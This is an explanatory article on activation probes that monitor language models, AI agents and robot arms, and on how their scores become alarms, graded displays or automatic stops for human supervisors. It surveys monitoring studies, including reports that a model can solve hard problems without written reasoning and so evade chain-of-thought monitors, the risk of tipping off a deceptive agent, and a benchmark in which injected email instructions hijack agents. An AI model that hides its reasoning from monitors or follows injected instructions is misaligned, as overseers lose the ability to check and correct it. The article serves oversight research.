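# Warnings from activation probes: how to show them to the people who supervise robots and AI agents

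## What a probe measures and what a warning must decide

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a neural network's internal numbers as the network runs and turns them into a score for one property, such as whether a user's request is harmful or whether a robot's grasp is about to fail. Researchers build probes for the language models behind chatbots, for AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) and for the networks that control robots. Someone has to decide whether the score should sound an alarm, appear as a reading on a screen, or stop the machine without waiting for a person. The right choice depends on how often the probe is wrong, how much time remains before the harm, and what the person who gets the warning can do about it. Very few experiments have tested probe warnings with the people who supervise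 robots and agents, so most of the evidence about how people respond comes from older alarms in places such as refineries, hospitals and railways.

Probes attract interest now because a more obvious way to monitor AI systems is getting weaker. Developers commonly have a second language model read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down before acting. In December 2026 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, published measurements of how well this still works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties this oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Hard problems used to force a model to write out its steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's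 GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed six-minute problems at best. Pachocki (2026) of OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent, and names activations as another place to look. Activations are part of the model's computation, which still has to happen when the model doesn't write out its reasoning.

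### Activations and the linear probe

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, each list has 8,192 numbers. A network that controls a robot produces activations in much the same way at each time step of a movement.

The simplest probe is linear. It has one weight for every number in the list, and it computes

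score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations and w is the list of weights. The product w·x is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a constant that shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any total z to a score between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −3 becomes 0.05. To train the probe, researchers run labelled examples through the network, store the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. This training does not change the network itself.

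In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes of this kind on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote and labelled about 8,000 training messages. The team then tested the probes on quite different material, including doctors' notes, social media posts about mental health and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

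Probes are attractive mainly because they take little compute. The model has already computed its activations while answering, so a linear probe adds only about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 8 billion parameters, monitoring the same text, needs about 16 billion per token. A developer can therefore use a probe to score every token of every conversation, but this produces far more scores than any person could look at.

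### One number from many

Someone therefore has to choose a rule for combining the scores of individual tokens or time steps into a single score, and the choice matters. Suppose a message has ten tokens, and w·x + b is −2 for nine of them and 4 for the other.

| Rule | Combined total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten tokens | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| Maximum | 4 | 0.98 |
| Highest rolling average over five tokens | −0.8 | 0.31 |

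At a threshold of 0.5, only the maximum rule raises an alarm, though all three rules use the same weights and message.

The best rule depends on how the danger appears. For high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from the mean and two weighted averages over the whole text. The maximum and the last token's score did worse. Their explanation is that the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation.

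Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They buried some of these requests in prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens of computer code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, in which harmless code swamped the few relevant tokens. The team also tried taking the highest value of a running average, in which each new token counts for half and everything before it for the other half. This cut the misses on long attacks to below 2% but raised false alarms on ordinary long prompts from 0.5% to nearly 14%. Their preferred design, which takes the highest of many weighted averages over ten-token windows, missed 3% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of ordinary long prompts.

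The same trade-off should hold for a robot, although these figures come from text. A gripper that starts to slip may show it for a fraction of a second, and a mean over a two-minute task would hide the signal. A maximum would let one noisy reading trigger the alarm. A rolling average rises only after several high readings, so the signal has to persist to trigger a warning. This shortens the lead time, which is the time between the warning and the harm.

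### From score to action

In a fully automatic system, as Kramár and colleagues describe it, a score above the threshold makes the system run a countermeasure instead of simply continuing its answer. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that an operator uses a score together with a rule for combining scores and a threshold that may stop a run, escalate a request or call a human. Involving a human adds more steps. The threshold triggers a message, which has to reach somebody who can understand it, choose an action and carry it out before the harm occurs. Even an excellent probe doesn't help an operator who is looking at another robot, or who reads "anomaly 0.7" and doesn't know what to do next.

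The choice of threshold also depends on how serious each kind of error is judged to be. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors on data not used for training. They gave false alarms on everyday traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions that look like attacks a weight of 2. They reasoned that real attacks are very rare and that a chatbot should almost never treat an ordinary user as a criminal. The supervisor of a surgical robot would presumably choose different weights, and so get a different threshold from the same scores.

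A warning can take three forms. A threshold alarm is a tone, light or message that comes on when the score passes the threshold, to signal that the situation needs a timely response. A graded display shows how likely or serious the problem is, in several levels or on a scale, and the operator decides when to step in. An interlock automatically stops or limits the system when a condition is met, for example by freezing a robot arm or blocking a command.

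Each form of warning places different demands on the probe. For an alarm, the scores have to separate danger from normal work only at the threshold. A graded display uses the whole range of scores, so a reading of 0.3 has to be reliable too. An interlock stops the robot or agent without waiting for the operator, who then has no chance to catch a false alarm, so every false alarm causes a stoppage. Designers can also combine the three, for example with an amber light from 0.4, a tone at 0.6 and a stop at 0.9.

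Then there is the matter of who gets the warning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions automated safeguards and human review as the two things that monitoring can trigger, but "human" covers people in very different positions:

- The operator can see the robot or the agent's work and can intervene, if the warning leaves enough time.
- The end user, the person who typed the request, often knows at once whether the warning is mistaken. If that user is an attacker, though, the warning shows which wording to avoid next time.
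- The developer's review staff can read a whole conversation at leisure and compare it with others. They usually arrive too late to prevent the harm in the case before them.
- The agent itself can receive the warning as text, and could pause, check its work or ask for help. This looks sensible for honest mistakes and much less so for a probe that searches for deception, where it would amount to tipping off the suspect.

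How many false alarms are tolerable depends partly on who or what receives the warning. McKenzie and colleagues judged their probes too weak to use alone where a false alarm would directly affect users, but useful as a first filter, with a larger language model checking what they flag. Google already uses probes to detect misuse in its live Gemini chatbot.

### Counting the errors

Four quantities describe how a threshold performs. The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases that trigger an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger one. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, and precision is the share of alarms that are true. People often confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false, but the two can differ greatly.

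Suppose 10 out of 10,000 agent tasks are dangerous, and a probe detects 90% of the dangerous tasks and raises false alarms on 1% of the safe ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless tasks | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

The operator gets about 109 alarms, of which 9 are true: a precision of about 8%. More than nine times out of ten the alarm leads to nothing, even though the probe misjudges only one harmless task in a hundred. In general, with base rate p, detection rate d and false alarm rate f,

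precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

When p is small, the second term makes up most of the denominator. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the precision to 47%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks were dangerous, the original probe would reach 91%. Precision measured on a test set where half the tasks are dangerous is therefore a poor guide to the precision an operator will see at work.

The 8% alarm is still useful, because a task with an alarm is about eighty times as likely to be dangerous as a task picked at random, which has a 0.1% chance. Reviewers who can spend a minute on each of the 109 tasks with alarms would find nine of the ten dangerous tasks. An operator who has to stop all other work 109 times is much worse off, and false alarms add up further when a probe checks one task many times, as Gao works out for AI agents.

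Real probes can detect far fewer cases than the 90% in the example. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe tested by McKenzie and colleagues detected 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor in their comparison detected 55%. In the example, that probe would raise about 104 alarms, of which about four would be true. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first filter could run at a false alarm rate of 20 to 40%. It would then send between 2,000 and 4,000 of the 10,000 tasks to the next check, which is acceptable if a computer does that check but far too many for one person.

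Yet the same probe had an average AUROC of about 0.92. AUROC is the chance that a random dangerous case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures how well a probe ranks cases across all possible thresholds, including ones nobody would use. If 9 of 100 harmless cases score above every dangerous case and the other 91 score below them all, the AUROC is 0.91. But any threshold low enough to catch a dangerous case also flags those nine harmless ones, so the probe detects nothing at a false alarm rate of 1%. The detection rate at a tolerable false alarm rate is therefore a better measure of a probe used for warnings.

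A graded display also needs scores that are close to true probabilities. AUROC doesn't measure this because it depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can rank cases well even when its scores are far from true probabilities. The probes for high-stakes conversations consistently scored too low compared with GPT-4o's labels. In a plain-language summary of their work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues note that the scores would need correction before anyone based user-facing decisions on them. Even scores corrected perfectly on test data may be wrong in real use, where the share of high-stakes cases can differ. The researchers' test sets were half high-stakes and half low-stakes, so a well-calibrated score of 0.8 on them means odds of four to one that a case is high-stakes. If only one in 1,000 real cases is high-stakes, and the cases otherwise look the same, the odds become 4 to 999,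 and the display should show about 0.4% instead of 80%.

### What a score leaves open

One of the probes that McKenzie and colleagues built was given a message in which a user told a chatbot about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors and asked whether this was very wrong. The probe marked the message as high-stakes, but classed it as low-stakes when the researchers removed the word "emergency". That word had been among the strongest signs of high stakes in their training data, and they had already removed the messages that relied most on words of that kind. The probe did far better than simple word counting on the test sets, so it had learned more than a list of alarming words, but it evidently still relied partly on them.

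In their other hand-written tests, the probe made the more dangerous error of scoring harmful requests too low. Jokes sometimes lowered the score of a serious request. The probe could also miss a phrase such as "responsible money laundering", or a request for ways to harass people when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary. The operator could not have told from the score alone what had gone wrong in any of these cases. A high score means that the activations resemble those of training examples with a certain label, but it does not show which feature of the situation caused the resemblance or whether that feature matters.

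The labels here came from GPT-4o, so the probe predicts what GPT-4o would call high-stakes. People who checked a sample agreed with those labels 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time, which suggests that the labels are reasonable but the concept of high stakes is vague. Whether a robot dropped a glass can be labeled more reliably, so a probe for dropped glasses should be easier to trust.

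A probe's success at prediction does not establish that a system has hidden intent, so treating the probe as a lie detector calls for caution. Gao gives a mathematical reason. If a monitor has all the information that went into the activations, an ideal analyst could work out from that information anything the activations contain about the outcome. No real monitor is an ideal analyst, though, and a probe may well find in microseconds what a reader of the transcript would miss. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be found only by looking inside the system.

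Even when an alarm is correct, the operator still has to decide what to do. A probe for high-stakes conversations could give the same score to a nurse asking about a drug dose and a fraudster asking how to empty a pensioner's account, although the nurse needs a careful answer and the fraudster should be refused. To choose between these responses, the operator needs the request itself, some idea of who is asking, and a list of the actions still available.

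## Robot arms: from a failure score to a stop or a call for help

It is easier to define failure for a robot arm than "high stakes" for a conversation, because anyone watching can tell whether, for example, the arm put a mug on a plate. But the arm keeps moving before a warning reaches the operator, so even a correct warning may come too late. Since 2025, researchers have tried several failure detectors on robot arms, mostly in simulation. The detectors separate failing runs from successful ones fairly well on familiar tasks and less well on new ones.

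Most of them monitor a vision-language-action model, or VLA. This is a neural network that takes in camera images, a written instruction such as "put the mushroom on the plate" and usually the arm's current position, and outputs motor commands. Developers start from a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. OpenVLA, a public VLA with 7 billion parameters, produces one command at a time. Others produce a short sequence of commands, and the robot carries out the first few before the model processes new images and produces a new sequence.

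Vision-language-action models (VLAs) often fail on tasks they weren't trained on. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts typical success rates at 80 to 90% on training tasks and 30 to 60% on new ones. A robot that gets new instructions every day therefore needs a detector that works on tasks for which nobody has collected failure examples.

### How SAFE turns activations into an alarm

SAFE is the name of the detector as well as the paper, and much of the later work builds on it or competes with it. It works as follows:

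1. The researchers let the robot attempt many tasks and label each whole run as a success or a failure. Nobody has to mark the moment at which a run went wrong.
2. At each time step they take the activations from the VLA's last layer, just before the model turns them into a command, and combine them into one list of numbers.
3. A small network turns this list into a score. One version remembers earlier steps and gives a score between 0 and 1. A simpler version scores each step separately and adds up the results.
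4. Training pushes the score up at every step of the failed runs and down at every step of the successful ones.
5. In use, the detector compares the score with a threshold at every step. The first time the score is higher, it raises a failure flag, and either the system aborts the task or a person takes over.

The paper mentions aborts and takeovers in the same sentence, but only a takeover needs a free operator. An abort is an automatic interlock.

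The method can work across tasks because failures in different tasks produce somewhat similar activations. When Gu and colleagues plotted activations from ten simulated tasks, failing runs from different tasks clustered in the same region. In one run, the activations stayed outside that region until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

Across four combinations of VLA and simulator, the two versions of SAFE averaged an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.77 to 0.78 on new ones. The best alternative reached 0.74 on new tasks. Measures of the VLA's uncertainty about its next command did much worse, at 0.54 to 0.62. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step. In the paper's examples on a real arm, however, the flag went up after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. That is too late to save the grasp, though the flag can still save time or prevent further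 damage.

The simpler version would also make a poor graded display. Its total can only rise, so it would climb even during good runs and would never show the operator that a danger had passed.

### A threshold that changes over time

Scores drift during a run, so a fixed threshold may be too lax early on or too strict later. SAFE sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses successful runs left out of training to limit the false alarm rate.

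For example, suppose a team wants a fixed threshold that gives false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs. It notes the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 18th lowest of those scores. The highest score from a new successful run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%.

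SAFE does the same with a line that moves over time:

threshold at step t = μ(t) + h(t)

Here μ(t) is the average score of the successful runs at step t, and h(t) is a margin. The designer chooses α, and the method makes the margin just wide enough that a new successful run should stay below the line from start to finish with probability 1 − α. This probability applies to the whole run, which suits an operator because a single flag is enough to interrupt the work.

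The guarantee depends on the new run and the calibration runs being exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same mix of situations and their order doesn't matter. A new task breaks this assumption, and a worn gripper or different lighting may break it too. SAFE's threshold comes from familiar tasks, so the guarantee doesn't formally cover the new tasks the detector is meant for.

The guarantee also puts no limit on missed failures, so a detector whose score never changed would satisfy it. It doesn't give the precision of the alarms either, although Gu and colleagues write that a score above the line allows them to declare a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α". If 5% of runs fail, α is 5%, and the detector catches 60% of the failures, then the precision is about 39%, not 95%.

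### OpenVLA with part of the view blocked

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) asked whether a linear probe could recognise the steps just before a failure. They ran OpenVLA 20 times on each of five tasks in a simulator, then repeated the runs from the same starting positions with a black rectangle over part of the camera image. The robot succeeded in 57 of the 100 runs with a clear view and 17 of the 100 with a partly blocked one.

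A simple program marked the moment of failure as the point when the gripper closed on the wrong object, the arm dropped something, or progress stalled. If the program found none of these in a failed run, it used the end of the run. The probe had to give its highest scores to the 15 steps before that moment. It read layer 16 of the model's 32 layers and reached an AUROC of 0.972. Another monitor did not use activations. It measured how much the robot's next action changed when the image changed slightly, and it reached 0.496, which is no better than guessing.

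The probe looks weaker on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that accounts for how rare the dangerous steps are. This area is roughly the probe's average precision as the threshold drops to catch more of those steps, and it was only 0.352.

Mahato and Ren then turned the scores into warnings. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with a clear camera view, and required two high scores in a row before a warning began. Each warning lasted three steps, and the next could not begin for another five. The probe still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run when nothing blocked the camera.

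Much of this follows from the choice of threshold. By definition, 5% of steps score above a 95th percentile. The warnings covered 2.63% of steps, which implies runs of about 380 steps, so about 19 steps in an average run would score above the threshold. A long run has hundreds of chances to exceed this threshold because the 5% applies to *steps*. With a conformal threshold at α = 5%, 5% of successful *runs* would raise an alarm.

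Some of the 3.32 warnings may have been right, because the robot failed in 43 of the 100 clear-view runs in the main comparison. The count also comes from the same runs that set the threshold, so it isn't an estimate of the false alarm rate in later use.

There is even more reason to be cautious about the AUROC of 0.972, because the training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and the seed that controls the simulator's randomness. The probe may have been detecting a familiar scene, or how far the task had got, since many failures come late. When Mahato and Ren applied it without retraining to runs with a jittering camera image, the AUROC fell to 0.689. They tested one version of one model, only in simulation, and nobody checked the automatically assigned failure times by hand. They conclude that the activations contain information about approaching failure, but do not claim that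 the probe would predict failures in independent runs.

In exploratory runs, the warnings also controlled the robot. When a warning triggered an automatic abort, the layer-16 probe stopped about 91 of every 100 runs with a blocked view. Without any intervention, the robot had failed in 83 of 100, so at least eight of the stopped runs would presumably have succeeded. When a warning instead made the robot pause briefly, warnings came about 182 steps before the failure. This lead time is weak evidence of early detection, because the probe had learned to recognise only the last 20 steps and gave ten warnings per run, often enough that some would usually come early.

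### Finding the moment a failure begins

SAFE's training labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the first seconds, when the arm may be doing everything right. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, went through simulated runs frame by frame and marked where the robot first clearly went off course. To save labour, they first trained their detector on rough automatic signs of trouble, such as a frozen arm or abrupt changes of plan, then refined it with human marks for 15% of the runs on the training tasks.

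With the VLA π0, their detector was much better than SAFE at identifying which steps belonged to the failing part of a run. On seven new tasks, its AUROC was 0.91, against 0.77 for the better version of SAFE. On OpenVLA, it did no better than SAFE (0.67 against 0.68). At the most accurate threshold, the average alarm came before the average start of failure, but many individual alarms could still have been late.

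The frame-by-frame marks also identify runs that go wrong and then recover. If each run is labeled only by its final outcome, an alarm during such a run counts as false, even though an operator might have wanted it.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test of timing. They counted a failure as caught in time only if the alarm came no later than the failure in that same run. They trained their probe, VLA-TuG, on the steps of failed runs only up to the moment of failure. They reasoned that later steps would teach it to recognise a failure that has already happened, when it needs to recognise one beforehand. On LIBERO-X, their largest set of simulated tasks, the other labelling methods they tried caught fewer failures in time.

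They also rebuilt earlier detectors and ran them on the same data. The table gives the percentage of failures caught in time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Flagging runs at random from the first step would score 20%.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE (better version), new tasks | FailureSpot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, VLA π0.5 | 75 | 48 | 40 | 36 |
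| LIBERO-10, VLA GR00T | 71 | 47 | 51 | 45 |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 68 | 40 | 42 | 20 |
| LIBERO-X, new combination of known elements | 67 | 47 | 46 | 26 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 68 | 39 | 30 | 20 |
| Real arm | 48 | 26 | 25 | not tested |

VLA-TuG has a clear advantage when the robot needs a skill absent from training. In other tests, the differences are small or don't consistently favor one detector. Detection performance drops more from familiar to new tasks than it differs between most detectors, and on the real arm with a new task, both VLA-TuG and SAFE perform close to random flagging. The real-arm results also vary widely between data splits, and moving the marked failure times one second later puts SAFE ahead of VLA-TuG.

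FailureSpot's low scores conflict with the results in its own paper. Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt FailureSpot from the paper's description because there was no public code, and they used a Gemini model instead of people to mark the failure times. The table is therefore fairly weak evidence against FailureSpot.

### Detectors that don't need failed runs, or don't read the VLA

Collecting failed runs takes time and can damage equipment. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining two checks. One measures how far the last-layer activations lie from those produced by the robot's training data. The other compares each new plan with the part of the previous plan the robot has not yet carried out. The system raises an alarm if either measure passes its threshold. Neither check is strictly a probe, because neither trains a classifier on labelled examples.

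On six real tasks with two VLAs, the combination's area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, depending on the task and model. Averaged over thresholds, the alarm came between 8% and 49% of the way through a failed run, with a missed failure counted as 100%. These percentages are measured from the start of the run and don't show how much warning the alarm gave before the failure. An alarm a quarter of the way through is late if the robot dropped the cup in the first few seconds.

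VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that does the wrong thing confidently, for example by ignoring the instruction, because its activations look ordinary and its plans are consistent with one another. Such failures may be common, since acting on the wrong object was the most frequent failure in Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-X data, at 37%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) works from outside the network, tracking the objects in the camera image and comparing their movements and relative positions with expert demonstrations. Its better method had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.81 on each of two datasets, where the best competing method reached 0.44 and 0.35. The method has to tell objects apart, so the tests left out tasks with liquids and soft materials.

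*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on the activations of a world model, a separate network that predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its plan. The detector doesn't read the VLA's activations either. On simulated household tasks that took more than 8,500 steps on average, its AUROC was 0.76, against 0.72 for SAFE. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was 0.78 against 0.64. The paper reports each method at the α that gave the best balanced accuracy, so these accuracies are probably somewhat optimistic.

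In principle Foresight can monitor any robot policy (the model that controls the robot), but its results depend on the policy it was trained on. A detector trained on runs of π0.5 had an AUROC of 0.94 on runs of a simpler policy called ACT, but one trained on ACT had an AUROC of only 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes. For example, if told to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, it might miss the lion, take the banana and go back for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT may mistake this for a failure. Anyone who replaces or updates a robot's policy should therefore test its detector again. World models also need a lot of computing time, which makes them less suitable for fast movements.

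### Do the promised false alarm rates hold?

Podolinsky and colleagues tested this directly in 14 rounds on LIBERO-X, with different training data or new tasks. They applied SAFE's moving threshold to their own probe and compared it with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. This procedure accepts a threshold only if the calibration runs support both a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. If no threshold passes, it returns none. These are the average results when they asked for false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs:

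| | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE's method: false alarm rate | 18% | 31% |
| SAFE's method: failures caught in time | 54% | 47% |
| Learn-then-Test: false alarm rate | 10% | 16% |
| Learn-then-Test: failures caught in time | 58% | 37% |

On new tasks, the 20% limit held in 21% of rounds with SAFE's method and in 71% with Learn-then-Test. The comparison somewhat favors Learn-then-Test, because it found an acceptable threshold in only seven of the 14 rounds and its averages leave out the other seven, which may have been harder. When the team asked for a false alarm rate of at most 10%, Learn-then-Test found no acceptable threshold in any round. Such a result is useful before deployment, because the buyer learns that the probe can't support the rates they want.

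Even the better false alarm rate, 16%, would be hard to tolerate. An arm that successfully completes 200 new tasks in a day would stop or call for help unnecessarily 32 times.

Together, the two limits also guarantee a minimum precision, which Podolinsky and colleagues put at 71% for this setting. But more than half of their calibration runs were failures. For a robot that fails in 5% of its runs, the same limits guarantee a precision of only about 8%.

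### Telling the operator what is wrong

An operator who gets an alarm needs to know whether the gripper is stuck or the arm is about to lift the wrong bottle. VLA-TuG has a second output that classifies the failure as one of ten types, including a failed grasp, the wrong object, the wrong destination, a dropped or displaced object, and a lack of progress. For the accuracy test, Podolinsky and colleagues merged the rare types, leaving seven in simulation and five on the real arm. They gave each type equal weight.

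At the first alarm, the probe identified the right type of failure in 34 to 36% of cases on familiar simulated tasks and in 20 to 26% on new ones, compared with 14% for guessing. Its three most likely types included the right one in 56 to 60% of cases on new simulated tasks, compared with 43% for three random choices out of seven. On the real arm, it was right 54% of the time on familiar tasks but only 22% on new ones, where guessing would give 20%.

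On a new task, a message such as "failed grasp" would be wrong about three times out of four, and could lead the operator to check the wrong thing. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest responding to the riskiest of the three most likely failure types. This could help a system choose between a retry and a full stop, but a person still wouldn't know what to fix. A live camera view would probably help the operator more than the label at its present accuracy.

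### Seconds to take over

None of these papers tested people who received the alarms and had to take over. Mahato and Ren state that they did not test a supervisor. Ma and colleagues leave intervention and recovery to future work, and Seligmann and colleagues do the same with human takeover. Other researchers have proposed using a robot's uncertainty to call in an expert during training, and studies of operators may exist elsewhere in robotics. The detection rates above come from recorded or simulated runs, so they don't show how quickly an operator would respond, or whether the operator would still respond after repeated false alarms.

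Operators may have very little time to respond to an alarm. In Podolinsky and colleagues' real-arm data, more than half the failures were failed grasps, which happened on average 4.7 seconds after the start of the run. Even an alarm at the first step would leave an operator less than five seconds to notice it, look at the right arm, understand the problem and take the controls. An operator in charge of several arms would have little chance of doing all this in time.

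An automatic pause avoids this problem if the arm can safely hold still. In their demonstrations, Podolinsky and colleagues paused the VLA when the score passed the threshold, moved the arm or its camera towards the right target, and let the VLA continue. In one, the arm then picked up a mushroom that it would otherwise have missed. These are single examples, and the team did not measure how often such corrections work. If the system calls a person for help, pausing first would remove most of the time pressure, but every false alarm would also stop the arm. A pause would not help where stopping is itself dangerous, for instance when the arm has already begun to tip a full glass.

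## AI agents: a test of whether probe scores make usable alarms

An AI agent can often wait while someone checks a warning, because stopping it between two actions doesn't drop or spill anything. But an agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and a probe that scores every step could raise a false alarm at any of them.

Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, tested whether probes can work within a fixed limit on false alarms. For each of four benchmarks, Gao set two thresholds, meant to keep the false alarm rate to 5% and 10%. To pass, a probe had to detect at least 80% of the relevant cases at both thresholds, and none did. On two benchmarks, though, a monitor that used activations as well as text clearly outperformed one that read only text.

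### What the probes had to predict

The first two benchmarks consist of single requests, and the other two put an agent to work.

- **Models Under Pressure** is the collection of high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues. The probe reads a message and predicts whether it is high-stakes. The rates in the audit fit the 604 doctors' notes in that collection.
- **LASR** consists of requests to Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The probe predicts whether the model will refuse, before it writes its first word. A refusal is not a danger, but the statistics work in the same way.
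- **AgentDojo** tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. As described in *AgentDojo* (2024), it has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. The probe reads the agent's activations just after the hidden instructions arrive and predicts whether the agent will carry them out.
- **ST-WebAgentBench**, by Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, gives web agents office tasks with rules attached, such as asking the user before deleting a customer record. Gao used the tasks in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer relations. Before each browser action, the probe predicts whether the task will fail.

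In each setting, Gao compared a probe, a monitor that read only the text available at the same moment, and a combination of the two. The text monitors were fairly strong, since on all but the first benchmark they included forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters, twice the size of the one running the agents.

Gao used separate groups of cases for training, setting thresholds and testing. On the two agent benchmarks, Gao fixed the probe's layer, the rule for combining scores and the thresholds before generating the test runs, then used those runs only once. This prevents a researcher from trying many versions and reporting the one that did best. The evidence from the other two benchmarks is weaker in this respect because Gao had already seen earlier results on them.

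### How false alarms add up over a task

Suppose a probe raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless steps. It stays silent on any one step with probability 0.95. If the steps are independent, it stays silent on all ten steps of a task with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore about 40%. For n steps and a false alarm rate of p per step,

task-level false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

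The same formula gives the rate per step that a designer would need for a limit of 5% per task.

| Checks in one task | False alarm rate per task, at 5% per check | Rate per check needed for 5% per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.02% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.51% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% |

The SuiteCRM test runs averaged about 13 checks each. If the checks were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per check would cause at least one false alarm in nearly half of harmless runs of that length.

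Real checks are rarely independent, since a suspicious-looking step often follows another. With ten checks that each have a 5% false alarm rate, 5% of tasks would be interrupted if the false alarms always occurred together, and 50% if no task ever had more than one. An operator therefore can't work out how many tasks will be interrupted from even a precise per-step rate alone.

The simplest solution is to set the threshold from the highest score in each harmless task, as in the conformal example for robot arms. Those scores already reflect any dependence between steps. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) did this for text from language models in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. They counted an output as one false alarm if any step crossed the threshold. Their thresholds kept false alarms within the chosen limits on mathematical solutions and on conversations in which testers tried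 to provoke harmful answers.

A designer still has to decide what counts as one task. On AgentDojo, Gao ran each case ten times and treated the ten attempts as one task, as if the system kept retrying. A single high score in a harmless attempt then counts as a false alarm for the whole case. This is a strict test, and it doesn't fit an agent that tries once and stops.

### Why a 5% limit needs 59 harmless cases

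A threshold that gave few false alarms during calibration may have done so by luck. Gao therefore required 95% confidence that the threshold's true false alarm rate was within the limit.

Suppose a team runs its agent on m harmless tasks and sets the threshold at the highest score from any of them. Some level, unknown to the team, separates the top 5% of all harmless tasks from the other 95%. The threshold can be too low only if all m tasks came from the lower 95%, and the chance of that is 0.95^m. The team wants this chance to be at most 5%:

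0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

With 58 tasks the chance of a bad threshold is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. For a limit α and a permitted chance δ of a bad threshold, the team needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) harmless cases. At 95% confidence, the team needs 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Teams whose agents rarely do anything dangerous may well need the stricter limits, because otherwise most of their alarms will be false.

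The formula predates language-model monitoring. It appears in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), and engineers who run computer simulations know the same calculation as Wilks' formula. The conformal thresholds for robot arms give a weaker guarantee, since their limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Nineteen calibration cases are enough for an average limit of 5%.

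The extra certainty reduces detection. A new harmless task has a 1 in 60 chance of scoring above the highest of 59 others, so the team operates at an expected false alarm rate of about 1.7% to be confident of staying below 5%. A larger calibration set allows a lower threshold. With 93 cases, the team can use the second-highest score as the threshold, according to the documentation for OpenTURNS, a statistical software library. On LASR, Gao had 372 harmless cases and could use the twelfth-highest score.

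As with the conformal thresholds, the limit holds only if later tasks come from the same mix as the calibration cases, and it doesn't cover missed dangers. The calibration cases must also be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case.

### What the thresholds caught

The table gives the main results. Each "limit" is the false alarm rate that the threshold was meant to guarantee. The rates in the test follow it.

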